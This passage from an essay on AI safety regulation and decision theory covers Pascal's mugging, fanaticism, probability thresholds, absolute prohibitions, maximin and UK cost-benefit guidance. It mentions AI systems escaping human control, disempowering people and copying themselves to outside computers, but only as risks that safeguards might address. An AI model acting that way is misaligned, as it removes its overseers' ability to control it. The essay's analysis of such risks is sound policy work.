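Regimes have always depended on people who could strike, rebel or refuse orders, which gives some reason to expect recovery. Bostrom also thinks that the longer a stagnant civilisation lasts, the more likely something is to end the stagnation. But Kulveit and colleagues and Forethought fear that AI would remove the dependence on people. In that case, past regimes would be a poor guide to how long the next one would last.

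A regulator could at least look for conditions that would make recovery possible. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision. These figures would show how much influence people have lost, but not whether they could regain it. To judge that, the regulator would have to ask who could still replace the systems or change their objectives, and whether essential services could run without them in the meantime.

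## Should a very small or speculative chance of extinction override every cost?

The more humanity's survival is worth, the smaller the chance of extinction that can justify a given cost. Suppose a stranger writes to an AI company with a far-fetched story about how its next model will end humanity, and demands £1 billion of changes. The company's engineers put the chance that the story is true at one in a trillion. The company bears the burden of proof and can't prove that the chance is lower. If survival is worth more than a trillion times £1 billion, the company has to make the changes, and the same reasoning would apply to the next stranger who makes such a demand.

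Philosophers call the view behind this result *fanaticism*. It holds that any chance of a large enough gain or loss, however small the chance, outweighs any certain, moderate one. Many philosophers reject theories that imply it. Unlike the argument from infinite severity, fanaticism requires only finite stakes, provided their size has no upper limit.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example is Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money tomorrow. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims he can magically add any finite number of happy days to Pascal's life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has this power and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and he values the money in his wallet at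 one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives Pascal an expected gain of 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem. In his version, which is closer to a safety decision, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, according to an EA Forum entry also called *Pascal's mugging*. Suppose someone threatens to cause human extinction by magic unless an AI developer pays £1 million, and the developer gives the threat Pascal's probability. The table applies the test to the payment, using HSE's figure of £2,264,000 per death averted.

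| Lives at stake | Expected deaths averted | Safety benefit | Most the developer must spend at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (people alive today) | 0.00000082 | £1.86 | £18.60 |
| 10^16 | 1 | £2,264,000 | £22.6 million |
| 10^52 | 10^36 | £2.3 × 10^42 | £2.3 × 10^43 |

The developer can ignore the threat if only people alive today count, but must pay, even at a disproportion factor of one, if we use Bostrom's smaller estimate of future lives.

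Pascal's first defence, that bigger promises are less believable, works against a mugger who makes up the numbers. It works less well here because the figure of 10^52 lives comes from estimates about space and computing that don't depend on the mugger's honesty. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a man in a pub for a pint and, instead of claiming magical powers, relies on plausible claims about the long-term future and the tiny but real chance that an everyday action affects it.

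### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

It is surprisingly hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and then keeps offering swaps. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each seems a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

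The same sequence works with deaths.

| Step | Deaths | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 9 | 1 billion | 99.1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each step seems worse than the one before. If so, the last step seems to be worse than one certain death, and a regulator should let someone die to avoid it. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three possible responses:

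- *Recklessness* accepts the conclusion. For any certain harm, however great, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite harm so large that a risk of it at that probability is worse.
- *Timidity* rejects at least one of the steps. At some point, a slight fall in probability matters more than any increase in the number of deaths.
- *Non-transitivity* accepts every step but denies that they add up. A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C.

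The sequence can reach any probability above zero, whatever the exact numbers, as long as some increase in deaths can always make up for some slight fall in probability.

Recklessness is almost the same as fanaticism, and it also makes the test collapse. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite loss outweighs any certain loss, the same chance of an infinite loss must outweigh it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that nobody can achieve anything infinitely good. If these descendants are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything they have looking for a way to achieve it, and give up the utopia they could have built.

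Reckless people also face a paradox about gambles. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the game's expected value, which is therefore infinite. This makes the game better than any prize it can give, so a player would swap whatever they won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory allows gambles like this, unless it gives up the even more basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

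If only people alive today count, a regulator never has to choose between these responses, because the tenth step would need 10 billion deaths and only 8.2 billion people are alive. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this limit by imagining an infinite population, but safety law doesn't have to assume one. If future generations are excluded and every death counts equally, the smallest chance of extinction that could outweigh one certain death is about 1 in 8.2 billion.

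### Wilkinson's defence

Some philosophers think we should accept fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better.

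He gives little weight to the intuition that this is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Suppose someone thinks that no benefit, however large, at a one-in-a-trillion chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If they would still take some such gamble over saving one life, multiplying both benefits by 1,000 reverses their preference, even though only the scale has changed. If they would refuse every such gamble for even the most trivial certain benefit, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like,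 where an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

His most striking argument concerns a person who ranks options by the total value of everything that ever happens, and who prefers saving one life to a long shot. This person doesn't know how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If they are uncertain enough about this, adding the unknown value to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as saving the life to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. They should then prefer the long shot, even though nothing they do can affect the Indus Valley. Yet if they studied the valley and learned how well people lived there, they would again prefer saving the life, whatever they found.

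This is a serious problem for a theory of what makes the whole world better, but less so for a safety regulator, who compares a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents and has no reason to add up the value of all history. Beckstead and Thomas mention objections to judging actions only by the difference they make, so the regulator may not avoid the problem completely.

Someone who accepts Wilkinson's arguments can still refuse the stranger's demand for £1 billion. Fanaticism implies that some stake is large enough to justify the cost at a one-in-a-trillion chance, but the lives of everyone alive today may not be a large enough stake, since a trillionth of their value is about £18,600.

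### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The oldest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith defend versions of this approach.

In Wilkinson's account, Monton argues that expected value is a good guide for someone who faces the same gamble many times, but we only live once. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so a fanatical policy can succeed across all of them. But in the mugging, the world would run out of money before the policy was likely to succeed. If it paid £1 million to every mugger whose story had a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being true, it would use up its £400 trillion of wealth after 400 million payments, and the chance that any of them had prevented anything would be 1 in 25 million.

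Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so if we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the new threshold needs a margin of error as well, so we could then ignore outcomes twice as likely, then three times as likely, and eventually all outcomes.

Proposed thresholds differ widely. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. Under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, the £5 billion safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million could be worth nothing. Under Monton's, the safeguard's benefit counts in full,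 and the mugger's threat is just small enough to ignore. Applied to yearly risks, Buffon's threshold would let a firm ignore every risk below the level that HSE calls intolerable for the public.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that whether we can ignore a risk then depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose AI has a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, and a developer divides this into 1,000 equally likely routes. Each route has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so on Buffon's threshold the developer could ignore them all. Barrington adds that people who ignore a possibility stop caring whether its probability falls further or how bad it would be.

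A better version, *tail discounting*, ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small total probability at each end, except to break ties. Dividing extinction into the different ways it could happen then makes no difference. Harris reports that the philosopher Petra Kosonen thinks this version would not dismiss extinction, because extinction is plausibly likely enough to fall outside the ignored part. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under this version, creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

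More sophisticated thresholds for ignoring small probabilities may not help. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for doing so either gives fanatical results or makes preferences circular. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that avoiding fanaticism in every case conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences should not be circular, a minimal dominance principle holds, and any outcome could be better or worse.

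These are objections to thresholds as part of a theory of ideal rationality. A regulator could still use a threshold to save time, as long as developers can't choose how to divide up the risk.

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

Another option is to limit value, so that beyond some point extra deaths make an outcome hardly any worse. The devil's sequence then stops, because at some step multiplying the deaths by ten no longer outweighs a slight drop in probability.

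A limit on how much a harm can count leads people near the limit to take strange risks. If harm reaches its maximum at 10^16 lives, losing 10^30 lives counts as no worse, so a regulator should prefer a 50 per cent chance of losing 10^30 lives to a 50.1 per cent chance of losing 10^16. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about harms even harder to defend than timidity about gains, partly for this reason. A limit can also make the value of helping people today depend on how much good or bad has already happened in distant galaxies.

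Regulators who are only fairly confident in the limit may not escape fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas show that giving some credence to a theory without a limit, and averaging the theories as one would ordinary risks, leads to recklessness. Regulators could avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most likely.

For a regulator, though, the risk of being swayed by anyone with a story about extinction is more immediate than the risk of being wrong about 10^30 lives. Counting only people alive today limits the stakes without making any death count for less, but it leaves out everyone who might live later. A regulator who wants to include future people has to choose a limit or accept some degree of fanaticism.

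### Foreseeable risks

Under British safety law, whether a risk counts depends on the reasons for believing in it. ONR expects firms to assess only risks that are "reasonably foreseeable" and within their control or influence. It cites two criminal appeals, the Science Museum case of 1993 on what risk means and the Tangerine Confectionery case of 2011 on foreseeability. The harm doesn't have to be likely, because ONR includes "the mere possibility of causing harm" if it is reasonably foreseeable.

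HSE's conditions for invoking the precautionary principle are similar. In its withdrawn circular, HSE set no minimum probability, but inspectors needed either evidence of the danger or a "plausible causal hypothesis" for it.

Bostrom's mugger fails this test because he offers neither evidence nor a plausible mechanism. The stranger's letter also fails, unless it describes a mechanism that engineers can take seriously. But the asteroid that Nordhaus imagined, with a 1 in 10^20 chance of hitting the Earth, passes easily because scientists understand how an asteroid could kill everyone. If only people alive today count, then by the formula, removing that risk is worth only about a fiftieth of a penny.

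Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a similar distinction between low objective chances, like those in a fair lottery, and low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. Someone could ignore the mugger's magic because it is speculative and still buy a lottery ticket with the same odds. Kaczmarek argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* that rational people may ignore outlandish possibilities, and contrasts a mugger who offers to cast a spell with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children.

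A foreseeability requirement therefore answers the mugger, but part of the problem remains, because courts must decide what counts as "plausible". A series of small changes could turn a sensible story about an AI system escaping human control into an absurd one, and a court would have to decide where the story stops being plausible. This may be tolerable, because courts apply vague words all the time, and Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might be easier to defend than a precise one. But honest experts can disagree about whether a mechanism is plausible, just as they can about a probability.

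Developers would struggle to argue that loss of control in general is unforeseeable, since several of them have published policies on it. They would have a better case for calling a specific mechanism unforeseeable if nobody had described it. The foreseeability test also excludes dangers that a reasonable firm could not have foreseen, which is a serious gap for a technology with no track record.

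The filter also does not limit spending on the risks that pass it. If 10^52 future lives count, one foreseeable mechanism with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction would justify any cost. The law avoids this result only if it also limits how large the stakes can be.

### Whether AI risk is a tiny probability

People who favour spending heavily on AI safety often reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent is 500 trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger. The EA Forum entry compares work on such risks to voting, which few people regard as giving in to a mugger. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, also finds it hard to reject mainstream longtermist projects without rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction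 ahead of everything else if the chance of success were only one in a quadrillion.

A high overall risk helps to show that the danger is foreseeable, but it doesn't show that a particular safeguard is worth buying, because the safeguard's benefit depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the risk is 5 per cent, the £5 billion safeguard removes only 1/50,000 of it.

However, a one-in-a-million chance is not unusually small in safety work. The second valve at the chemical plant lowered the chance of a fatal release by only 1 in 100,000 a year, but it would still have been compulsory if it had been cheap enough. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of cycling, which carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death every 35 miles. People still wear helmets, and the essay explains this by saying that we should judge helmets as a policy instead of one ride at a time. Someone who cycles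 35 miles a week for 50 years has about a 1 in 385 chance of being killed, which is well worth reducing.

The same reasoning supports judging AI safeguards together, since the legal duty would apply to every developer. According to Harris's summary, Kosonen thinks spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the reduction assumed for the £5 billion safeguard, and it costs far less.

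But the costs of safeguards also add up. Removing the whole 5 per cent risk one part in a million at a time would take 50,000 safeguards and cost £250 trillion, more than half the world's wealth. The benefits may not add up in the same way. The risks of a cyclist's rides are largely separate, but a thousand AI safeguards could all depend on the same theory of how AI systems fail. If that theory has a 1 per cent chance of being right, there is a 99 per cent chance that all thousand achieve nothing.

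A more basic difficulty is that the probability estimates may have little support. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises writers who assign "nontrivial" probabilities to disputed claims without substantial new arguments. It cites a blogger who suggests that the future might contain two to the power of a quadrillion happy minds, and notes that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of this would outweigh the usual figure of 10^52 lives. One in a trillion sounds cautious, but the blogger's argument would work equally well with one in a quadrillion.

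The one-in-a-million safeguard could have the same weakness. If everyone alive today counts, its cost is 0.27 times its benefit. If its true effect is one in a billion rather than one in a million, the benefit falls to £18.6 million and the cost is about 270 times the benefit, far above any factor in the guidance. An analyst who can't justify choosing one probability over the other hasn't shown whether the safeguard is required.

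In that situation, a regulator could apply HSE's condition to the safeguard as well as the danger, and ask for evidence or a plausible account of how the safeguard would prevent the harm. A payment to a mugger wouldn't meet this requirement, but some AI safeguards could. For example, engineers can test whether a control stops today's AI systems from copying themselves to outside computers, and explain why that might matter for a more dangerous system.

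## What does an absolute prohibition require when every option carries some risk?

A legislature that didn't want to put a monetary value on survival could forbid any action that might cause human extinction, however much it costs to refrain. People can follow this rule as long as at least one option carries no risk of extinction. If acting and refraining both carry that risk, the rule forbids both, which critics of precaution call paralysis.

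A prohibition worded as a ban on *causing* extinction still leaves a developer a lawful option, because stopping work on an AI system kills nobody. A government's position is harder because it must also protect people from pandemics and nuclear war, and the AI system it bans might have made those disasters less likely.

### Catastrophe on both sides

The paralysis objection is the main argument of *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), by the American legal scholar Sunstein. He accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, which says only that regulators need not wait for proof of harm. He objects to the strong form, which demands strict regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence or high the cost. He complains that the strong form "leads in no direction at all".

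Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but keep good drugs from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water might save between 5 and 112 lives a year, but the expense could close local water systems and push people onto private wells with even more arsenic. Sunstein adds that regulatory spending can itself cause deaths by making people poorer. Some researchers estimate one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million spent. He doesn't endorse either figure, but in the worst case a $200 million precaution might kill about 30 people, and the strong precautionary principle requires guarding against worst cases.

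None of these examples is a problem for a prohibition that covers only extinction. To show that this narrower rule can forbid every option, a critic needs a case in which every option carries some chance of extinction.

The philosopher Neil Manson argued that every option carries some risk of catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that he was attacking a "catastrophe principle", which requires precautions whenever an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe. Pascal argued for belief in God in much the same way, because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The standard reply is that there might instead be a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Likewise, for all anyone knows, the precaution could cause a catastrophe of its own. A ten-year delay to advanced AI might leave humanity unable to stop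 an engineered pathogen, or it might start a nuclear war between states that suspect each other of cheating.

A regulator can dismiss the vengeful God by requiring a plausible mechanism, as British law does by covering only foreseeable risks. Turner and Hartzell warn against requiring solid evidence, because the principle then can't guide anyone when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted its help. Pandemics and nuclear war have well-understood mechanisms, so requiring a plausible one doesn't rule them out, and the objection becomes more serious because each option carries a real danger.

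### Comparing total chances of extinction

Suppose a government can allow a powerful AI system now, delay it for ten years while researchers make it safer, or ban it permanently. The system would help detect new pathogens and prevent false alarms of missile attack. The table gives invented chances of extinction over the next fifty years.

| Option | Caused by AI | Caused by a pandemic or nuclear war | Total |
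|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 30 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 40 in 10,000 |
| Delay ten years | 10 in 10,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 25 in 10,000 |
| Ban for good | 0 | 30 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 |

An absolute prohibition on extinction risk rules out all three options. The cost test also fails if survival has infinite value. Compared with allowing the system now, delay lowers the risk from AI by 20 in 10,000, an infinite benefit, and raises the other risks by 5 in 10,000, an infinite sacrifice. Infinity divided by infinity is undefined, so there is no ratio to compare with a disproportion factor.

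The government can still compare the totals. Extinction is equally bad whatever causes it, so the option that makes it least likely is the best way to avoid it, whether survival is worth £18.6 quadrillion or has infinite value. Here that option is delay. (If part of the danger is permanent disempowerment, the government first has to decide what fraction of an extinction it counts as.)

Analysts can get this comparison wrong even when they use finite values. Suppose a delay lowers the risk of extinction from AI by 1 in 10,000 but raises the risk from pandemics by 9 in 10,000. An analyst who counts the added pandemic risk as part of the sacrifice, and then applies a factor of ten, could require the delay because the sacrifice is only nine times the benefit. Yet the delay makes extinction more likely. Analysts have to offset increases and decreases in the risk of the same harm against each other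 before they apply the factor.

Minimising total risk avoids paralysis but needs fairly good estimates. If the risk under a permanent ban were 24 in 10,000 instead of 30, the ban would be less risky than delay, but nobody can estimate such risks that precisely.

The rule also gives no weight to anything except extinction. A fourth option might combine the delay with closing most of the world's biology laboratories. Suppose it lowers the total risk from 25 to 24.9999 in 10,000, but costs £9 trillion and leads to a million deaths from diseases that researchers would otherwise have learned to treat. The rule would still require the closures, because they reduce the risk by a further 1 in 100 million. Among people alive today, that reduction averts 82 expected deaths, a benefit worth £186 million at HSE's figure, so the financial cost alone is about 48,000 times the benefit.

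Barrington quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's point that people who must always take the smallest available risk of killing someone would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". The obvious remedy is to let people ignore risks below some threshold, but this causes problems when they act more than once.

### Thresholds and combined acts

Philosophers have studied this problem for absolutist moral theories, which say that no amount of good can justify breaking certain duties, such as the duty not to kill an innocent person. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may be acting on purpose or may be innocent. An absolutist might say that the duty not to kill an innocent person applies only if the probability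 that the skier is innocent exceeds a threshold.

Now suppose two skiers are on separate slopes, each endangering a different group of ten people. The threshold for the chance of innocence is 5 per cent, and each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent, so shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8 per cent, so shooting both is impermissible, even though it consists only of two permissible shootings.

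AI releases would raise the same difficulty. If the threshold were a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, a developer could release a system with a 0.8 in 10,000 chance of causing it. Two such releases would together exceed the threshold, and a hundred would carry about a 0.8 per cent chance of extinction.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) replies that these duties protect individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if innocent, and shooting the other skier does not change the strength of that claim. So the threshold should apply to each skier's 4 per cent separately. This is a good answer for the skiers, but it fails for extinction because every release endangers the same people. After two releases, each person on Earth has faced a risk of 1.6 in 10,000. If the duty is owed to individuals, the risks to each individual have to be added up.

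Barrington offers a different theory, *filtered maximization*. People first rule out every act whose expected violation of duty is too great, and then choose whichever remaining act does the most good. In his example, Gary can drive to work in one of two cars, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. A crash in the Safe Car would kill one person. The Nuclear Car's battery runs the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, and a crash would kill 8 billion. Each killing scores −10 million, and the filter removes any act with an expected score below −1,000. The Safe Car scores −10 and passes. The Nuclear Car scores −80 billion and fails. (Barrington gives −8 billion, apparently through a slip in the probability, but the verdict is the same.)

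Unlike a threshold on probability alone, this filter accounts for the number of deaths. In Barrington's illustration, the limit is one expected killing per 10,000 acts, so an act that might kill all 8.2 billion people passes only if the chance is below 1 in 82 trillion. Allowing the AI system now and delaying it both exceed the limit by far. If the duty is only not to kill, the permanent ban passes, because a pandemic the government failed to prevent is not a killing by the government. The filter then selects the ban even though delay would make extinction less likely. If the duty also covers failing to protect people, all three options fail. Barrington leaves open what to do in that case, though he mentions ranking the rejected acts by how badly they violate the duty. That would bring back the rule of minimising total risk.

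The theory also doesn't settle what to do about combined acts, since two acts that each use 60 per cent of the allowance pass separately and fail together. Barrington discusses a related problem, which he finds hard to excuse. Someone points a gun with 99 of its 100 chambers loaded at a woman, Amber. Pulling the trigger is impermissible, however many other lives it might save. But if the person tosses 14 coins and pulls the trigger only if all land heads, the chance of killing Amber drops to about 1 in 16,500, and the act passes the filter. In the same way, a developer whose release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction could get under a limit of 1 in 10,000 by tossing seven coins and going ahead only if all land heads.

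A regulator can deal with repeated releases by setting one risk allowance for everything developers do in a period and subtracting the risk of each release from it. The regulator may then refuse the second developer to apply, even if its system is no riskier than the first. This is consistent because less of the allowance remains, though it seems unfair to the second developer. A developer might also try to reduce the risk of its decision by tossing coins to determine whether to release a system. The regulator could prevent this by judging the risk of the release itself instead of the risk of the decision to toss the coins. However, the regulator can't use an absolute prohibition to justify any allowance above zero.

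### Precaution against ruin

Defenders of strong precaution usually answer the paralysis objection by narrowing the principle. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would reserve it for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, such as human extinction. In those cases, they would require whoever proposes the activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else, and they include small-scale nuclear power in that category because its accidents are local and well studied.

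Taleb and colleagues give two reasons for treating ruin differently. One is that its harm is infinite, an argument with the problems already described. The other is that small risks accumulate. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin is 63 per cent after 10,000 repetitions and 99 per cent after 50,000. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

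This second argument doesn't depend on infinite values, and it is a strong reason not to approve AI systems one at a time because each adds little risk. But ruin is inevitable only if the risk keeps recurring and doesn't shrink too fast. If each repetition is half as risky as the last, the total risk never reaches 2 in 10,000. A dangerous step taken only once doesn't make ruin certain either. The same arithmetic also applies to the yearly risk of nuclear war, which continues while everyone waits for AI to become safer.

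Critics complain that under such a prohibition nobody could even cross the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else, which answers most of Sunstein's examples. Their case is less convincing when the precaution itself might let something terrible happen. They call the argument that genetically modified (GM) crops are needed to prevent famine deceitful, and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. That comparison assumes that the poor would survive if they declined to play. In the table, every option carries some risk of catastrophe, and the government can only choose how large a risk to take.

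In that situation, they advise removing the source of a threat instead of adding something new to counter it, because interventions in complex systems have unforeseen effects. Applied to AI, this favours slowing development over building AI systems to defend against pandemics or other AI systems. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but we can't conclude from it that slowing down has the lower total risk.

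Advanced AI fits Taleb and colleagues' definition of ruin fairly well, though a translation program doesn't. Developers can copy software around the world in minutes, extinction is irreversible, and nobody can be nearly certain that a system far more capable than people would be safe. But Taleb and colleagues also thought GM crops fell "squarely" under the principle, because their effects spread and nobody understood them fully. Twelve harmless years don't prove them wrong about GM crops, but many useful technologies would meet the same standard. A test that is so easy to meet can't justify prohibiting a technology regardless of what we would lose.

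### Avoiding the worst case

Under the *maximin* rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't use probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) bases a version of precaution on it. Gardiner imagines a choice between one option that leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another that leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would take the second option.

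Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from John Rawls's work on justice, and added the last one himself:

- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares little for what could be gained beyond the amount that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that are unacceptable.
- The threat is realistic.

Sunstein is more sympathetic to precaution in a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, than he was in 2003. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks with known probabilities and uncertainties without them. Sunstein discusses a principle for catastrophic harms that would rely on maximin, but he thinks Gardiner's conditions come close to making the rule trivial, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if it cost almost nothing. His example is a technology that might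 bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. Maximin would ban it, which is absurd if society can easily bear the loss. And a society that faced 20 possible catastrophes and spent all it had on removing the worst case of one would have nothing left for the other 19.

Sunstein would use the rule mainly when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, neither option offers hugely greater gains, and caution doesn't cause extremely large losses. In harder cases he relies on judgement, but he still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown, and he gives AI as an example.

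An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin approach. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), however, argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle does.

AI clearly meets Gardiner's condition about unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic enough that senior staff at AI companies take it seriously. It mostly meets his condition that reliable probabilities be unavailable. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between a 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years. But he also says that complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can often put limits on a probability they can't estimate precisely. If a safeguard's benefits outweigh its burdens even at the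 lowest credible risk, regulators don't need maximin to justify it.

Whether AI meets the condition about gains depends on the precaution. The £5 billion safeguard costs less than 0.01 per cent of a year's world output, so a government could reasonably care little about the money. A permanent ban fails the condition because it would give up what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A ten-year delay falls between the two, depending on how much the lost decade is worth.

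Comparing worst cases is a bigger obstacle. Extinction is the worst outcome of allowing the system, and if an engineered pandemic could realistically kill everyone, extinction is also the worst outcome of delaying or banning the system. Maximin then ranks all three options equally, even if one is a hundred times more likely than another to end in extinction. Its advocates could reply that a pandemic would almost certainly leave survivors, but that reply relies on probability, which maximin is supposed to avoid.

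A regulator can choose between risky options without exact figures if it has a defensible view about which one makes extinction less likely. This is easy for many safeguards. Testing whether an AI system can copy itself to outside computers, or protecting it from theft, has no obvious tendency to cause pandemics or wars, unless it delays something that would have prevented them. The objection that an absolute prohibition would rule out every option is therefore weak against such measures. It is serious for bans and long delays, which may reduce one extinction risk while increasing another.

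## Do the benefits that a safeguard delays or forgoes count against it?

Suppose a safeguard on an advanced AI system is an extra year of testing before release. The developer loses a year of sales. If the system would have helped doctors cure cancer, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. Under British guidance, the developer can count the lost profit as part of the sacrifice, but not the patients' deaths.

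### Whose losses count

ONR tells inspectors that risks and sacrifices outside a duty-holder's own undertaking are not valid in a cost-benefit analysis. For example, suppose a precaution at one nuclear site creates a risk that a neighbouring site must spend money to control. The first site's operator can't count that spending when arguing that the precaution is too expensive, unless the same company owns both sites. HSE also subtracts the firm's own savings from the cost of a measure, so a valve that stops a plant wasting gas has a lower net cost.

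So if the AI system would make a profit of £10 billion in a year and save lives worth £100 billion, the sacrifice is only the £10 billion. The developer might reply that ONR lets firms consider external sources of risk they can act on, and that cancer is one. But ONR presumably means hazards such as floods that could damage a plant. On the developer's reading, a drug company could leave out a guard rail because spending the money on research would save more lives.

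Regulators can take a wider view when they decide what to permit or enforce. ONR may consider the public interest and whether its decision would increase risks on somebody else's site. But it thinks it can't weigh national needs such as decarbonisation, even though delaying a nuclear power station may mean burning more gas. An AI regulator with similar powers would probably have to let ministers weigh benefits such as cures for cancer.

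The Ministry of Defence (MOD) counts more kinds of loss against a safeguard, because it defines the cost of reducing a risk to include "the loss of defence capability". Its managers can therefore object that a restriction would make a ship safer but less useful in a war. They can also temporarily continue an activity whose risk they could not normally justify, if stopping would endanger safety or national security more. This is roughly consistent with ONR's rule, because defence is MOD's job and MOD bears the loss. A public laboratory developing AI for the health service could make a similar argument more easily than a private company.

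Wider benefits count when regulators judge whether a risk is tolerable. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that people must balance safety against "the benefits that we would otherwise forego". The benefits of electricity help explain why society allows nuclear power, but once it does, a reactor's operator can't use them to justify leaving out a precaution.

This division works well for a shut-off valve, which leaves the plant running, but badly for a long delay, which is both a precaution and a decision to go without the technology. The division may also change, because HSE is reviewing its 2001 guidelines on reasonable practicability and the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce has proposed a test that would take into account whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity.

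If a government choosing a policy counts all 8.2 billion people whom AI might kill, it has no good reason to ignore the patients whom AI might save.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Jones, the economist who modelled spending on AI safety, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much extinction risk people should accept for the benefits of AI. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year it runs, but each year it has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the risk is as bad for them as losing 6 per cent of their consumption. The 10 per cent gain is larger, so under this model they should start using the AI.

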